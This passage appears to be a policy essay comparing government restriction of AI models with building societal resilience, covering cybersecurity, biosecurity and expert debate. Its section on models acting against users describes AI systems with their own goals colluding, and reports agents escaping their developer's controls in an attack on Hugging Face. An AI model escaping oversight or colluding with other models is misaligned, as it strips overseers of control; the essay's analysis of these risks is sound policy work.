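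Leicht and Phillips-Robins offer a different explanation of how a government could end up with harsh controls, in which modest preparation makes a crackdown less likely. If the government has no tests or standards ready when a frightening open-weight model appears, security agencies will find it easy to persuade political leaders to ban the model. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for AI models to be approved in much the same way as drugs.

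The June order shows the harm an improvised restriction can do. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reports that more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to lift the order because it was hampering defence. In August a group of senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that opaque or unpredictable standards can make even a justified intervention harmful (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

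Narayanan and Kapoor also consider restriction brittle. If most software relies on a few approved models, one flaw exposes all of it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The AI Futures Project replies that a government trying to cut off terrorists' money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both points hold, but for different emergencies, because having few suppliers makes a shared flaw worse and a dangerous product easier to withdraw.

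### What resilience can absorb

Cybersecurity provides good support for the fourth premise. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and societies responded with better browsers, faster updates and rewards for people who report flaws, instead of restricting computers. Software has also been better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw for years. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes, are free to download, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were rough, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

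In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience without relying on the risk of catastrophe. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in a complicated system whose parts react to each other quickly, however good its safety devices are. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents, most of them well short of a national disaster, and argues that countries able to absorb them will gain more from AI.

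Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year to each of two countries. The first loses $30 billion a year to accidents and misuse, while the second starts two years later but loses only $10 billion a year. Nine years after the first country started, both have gained $630 billion, and the second is ahead from then on.

Resilience is harder to achieve in biology, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible. Lawfare has also published the opposing view that resilience should be the cornerstone of biosecurity, because AI models that help design proteins are already circulating freely. But both articles recommend building defences in advance. A government that cannot recall the models still has to prepare, even if its preparations will be incomplete.

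To illustrate with rough numbers how the two approaches interact, suppose an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year.

| Measures | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Restriction that halves the chance | 5,000 |
| Defences that prevent 80 percent of the deaths | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,000 |

The restriction saves an expected 5,000 lives a year without the defences and 1,000 with them, so the case for it is strongest in a country that has neglected its defences.

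The line between the approaches is also less clear than it appears in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan count the screening of DNA orders as resilience. Yet a law requiring it would meet two of their three criteria for an extraordinary measure, because it would act before any attack and would burden thousands of harmless customers. They mainly object to restricting the AI model, which affects every use, when restricting the physical ingredient would affect far fewer.

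### Resilience that governments do not build

Governments have done little to build resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit is a weakness in their case for it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they consider the US federal government bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, takes one signature and puts most of the burden on others.

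A fair comparison would therefore weigh the resilience governments are likely to deliver against the restrictions they are likely to impose. Neither looked impressive in 2026, given the proposed cuts to the federal cybersecurity agency and the June export order. The Stimson Center thinks the two failures are connected, because restrictions compete with repairs for money and attention. That is plausible for attention but less so for money, since an export order costs the Treasury almost nothing.

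### A model that acts against its users

Most of this argument assumes that a person is misusing an AI model that follows instructions. Toner says her argument does not cover an AI that tries to take control itself, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

Resilience often relies on giving defenders good AI. The AI Futures Project objects that if the attackers' and the defenders' models both have goals of their own, neither side has a defence. The two models might make a deal with each other. The group compares this to espionage, where an intelligence agency needs secure computers but also has to worry that its own staff are working for someone else.

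Narayanan and Kapoor trust audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side, because the agents escaped their developer's controls but Hugging Face noticed them. A more capable system might have been harder to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe speculative, because further research may show that the true risk is zero. They reject estimates of its probability because there are no past cases or precise models to base them on, and they prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. The AI Futures Project answers that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, and nobody takes this as a reason to ignore the danger. This is a persuasive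 argument for preparing, but it does not show how much a government should spend, and a tenfold disagreement about the risk still matters for that decision.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and say that three would help whatever AI becomes. The fourth includes publishing open-weight models, making AI widely available for defence and having several competing regulators. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend them only cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

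They went further in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay written with members of the AI Futures Project. Both groups agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if, within a decade, it could do virtually everything that top human experts do, so much of their dispute is about timing. They also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks wrong, because a year after the essay an Anthropic model found a new attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption.

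### Policies that both sides accept

The joint essay supports the following:

- Developers should publish their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test frontier models during training as well as at the end.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should employ people who understand AI and can follow its progress.
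- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for companies that use AI to improve AI rapidly in secret.

Although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement will happen, they support the last proposal, which is to watch for it, because little would be lost by monitoring if they are right. The AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies".

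There is also some agreement on mild restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan describe American chip controls as a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, and they rank voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures. Toner favours short, targeted delays, provided governments use the time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to run voluntary reviews of new models and to develop tests for open-weight models on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They would combine this with DNA screening, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiles of protective equipment.

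The main remaining disagreement is whether a government should be able to stop a company from building or releasing a model before the model has harmed anyone. Independent audits would give officials better evidence for that decision, but the companies that signed the White House agreement have so far promised less than either camp wants.
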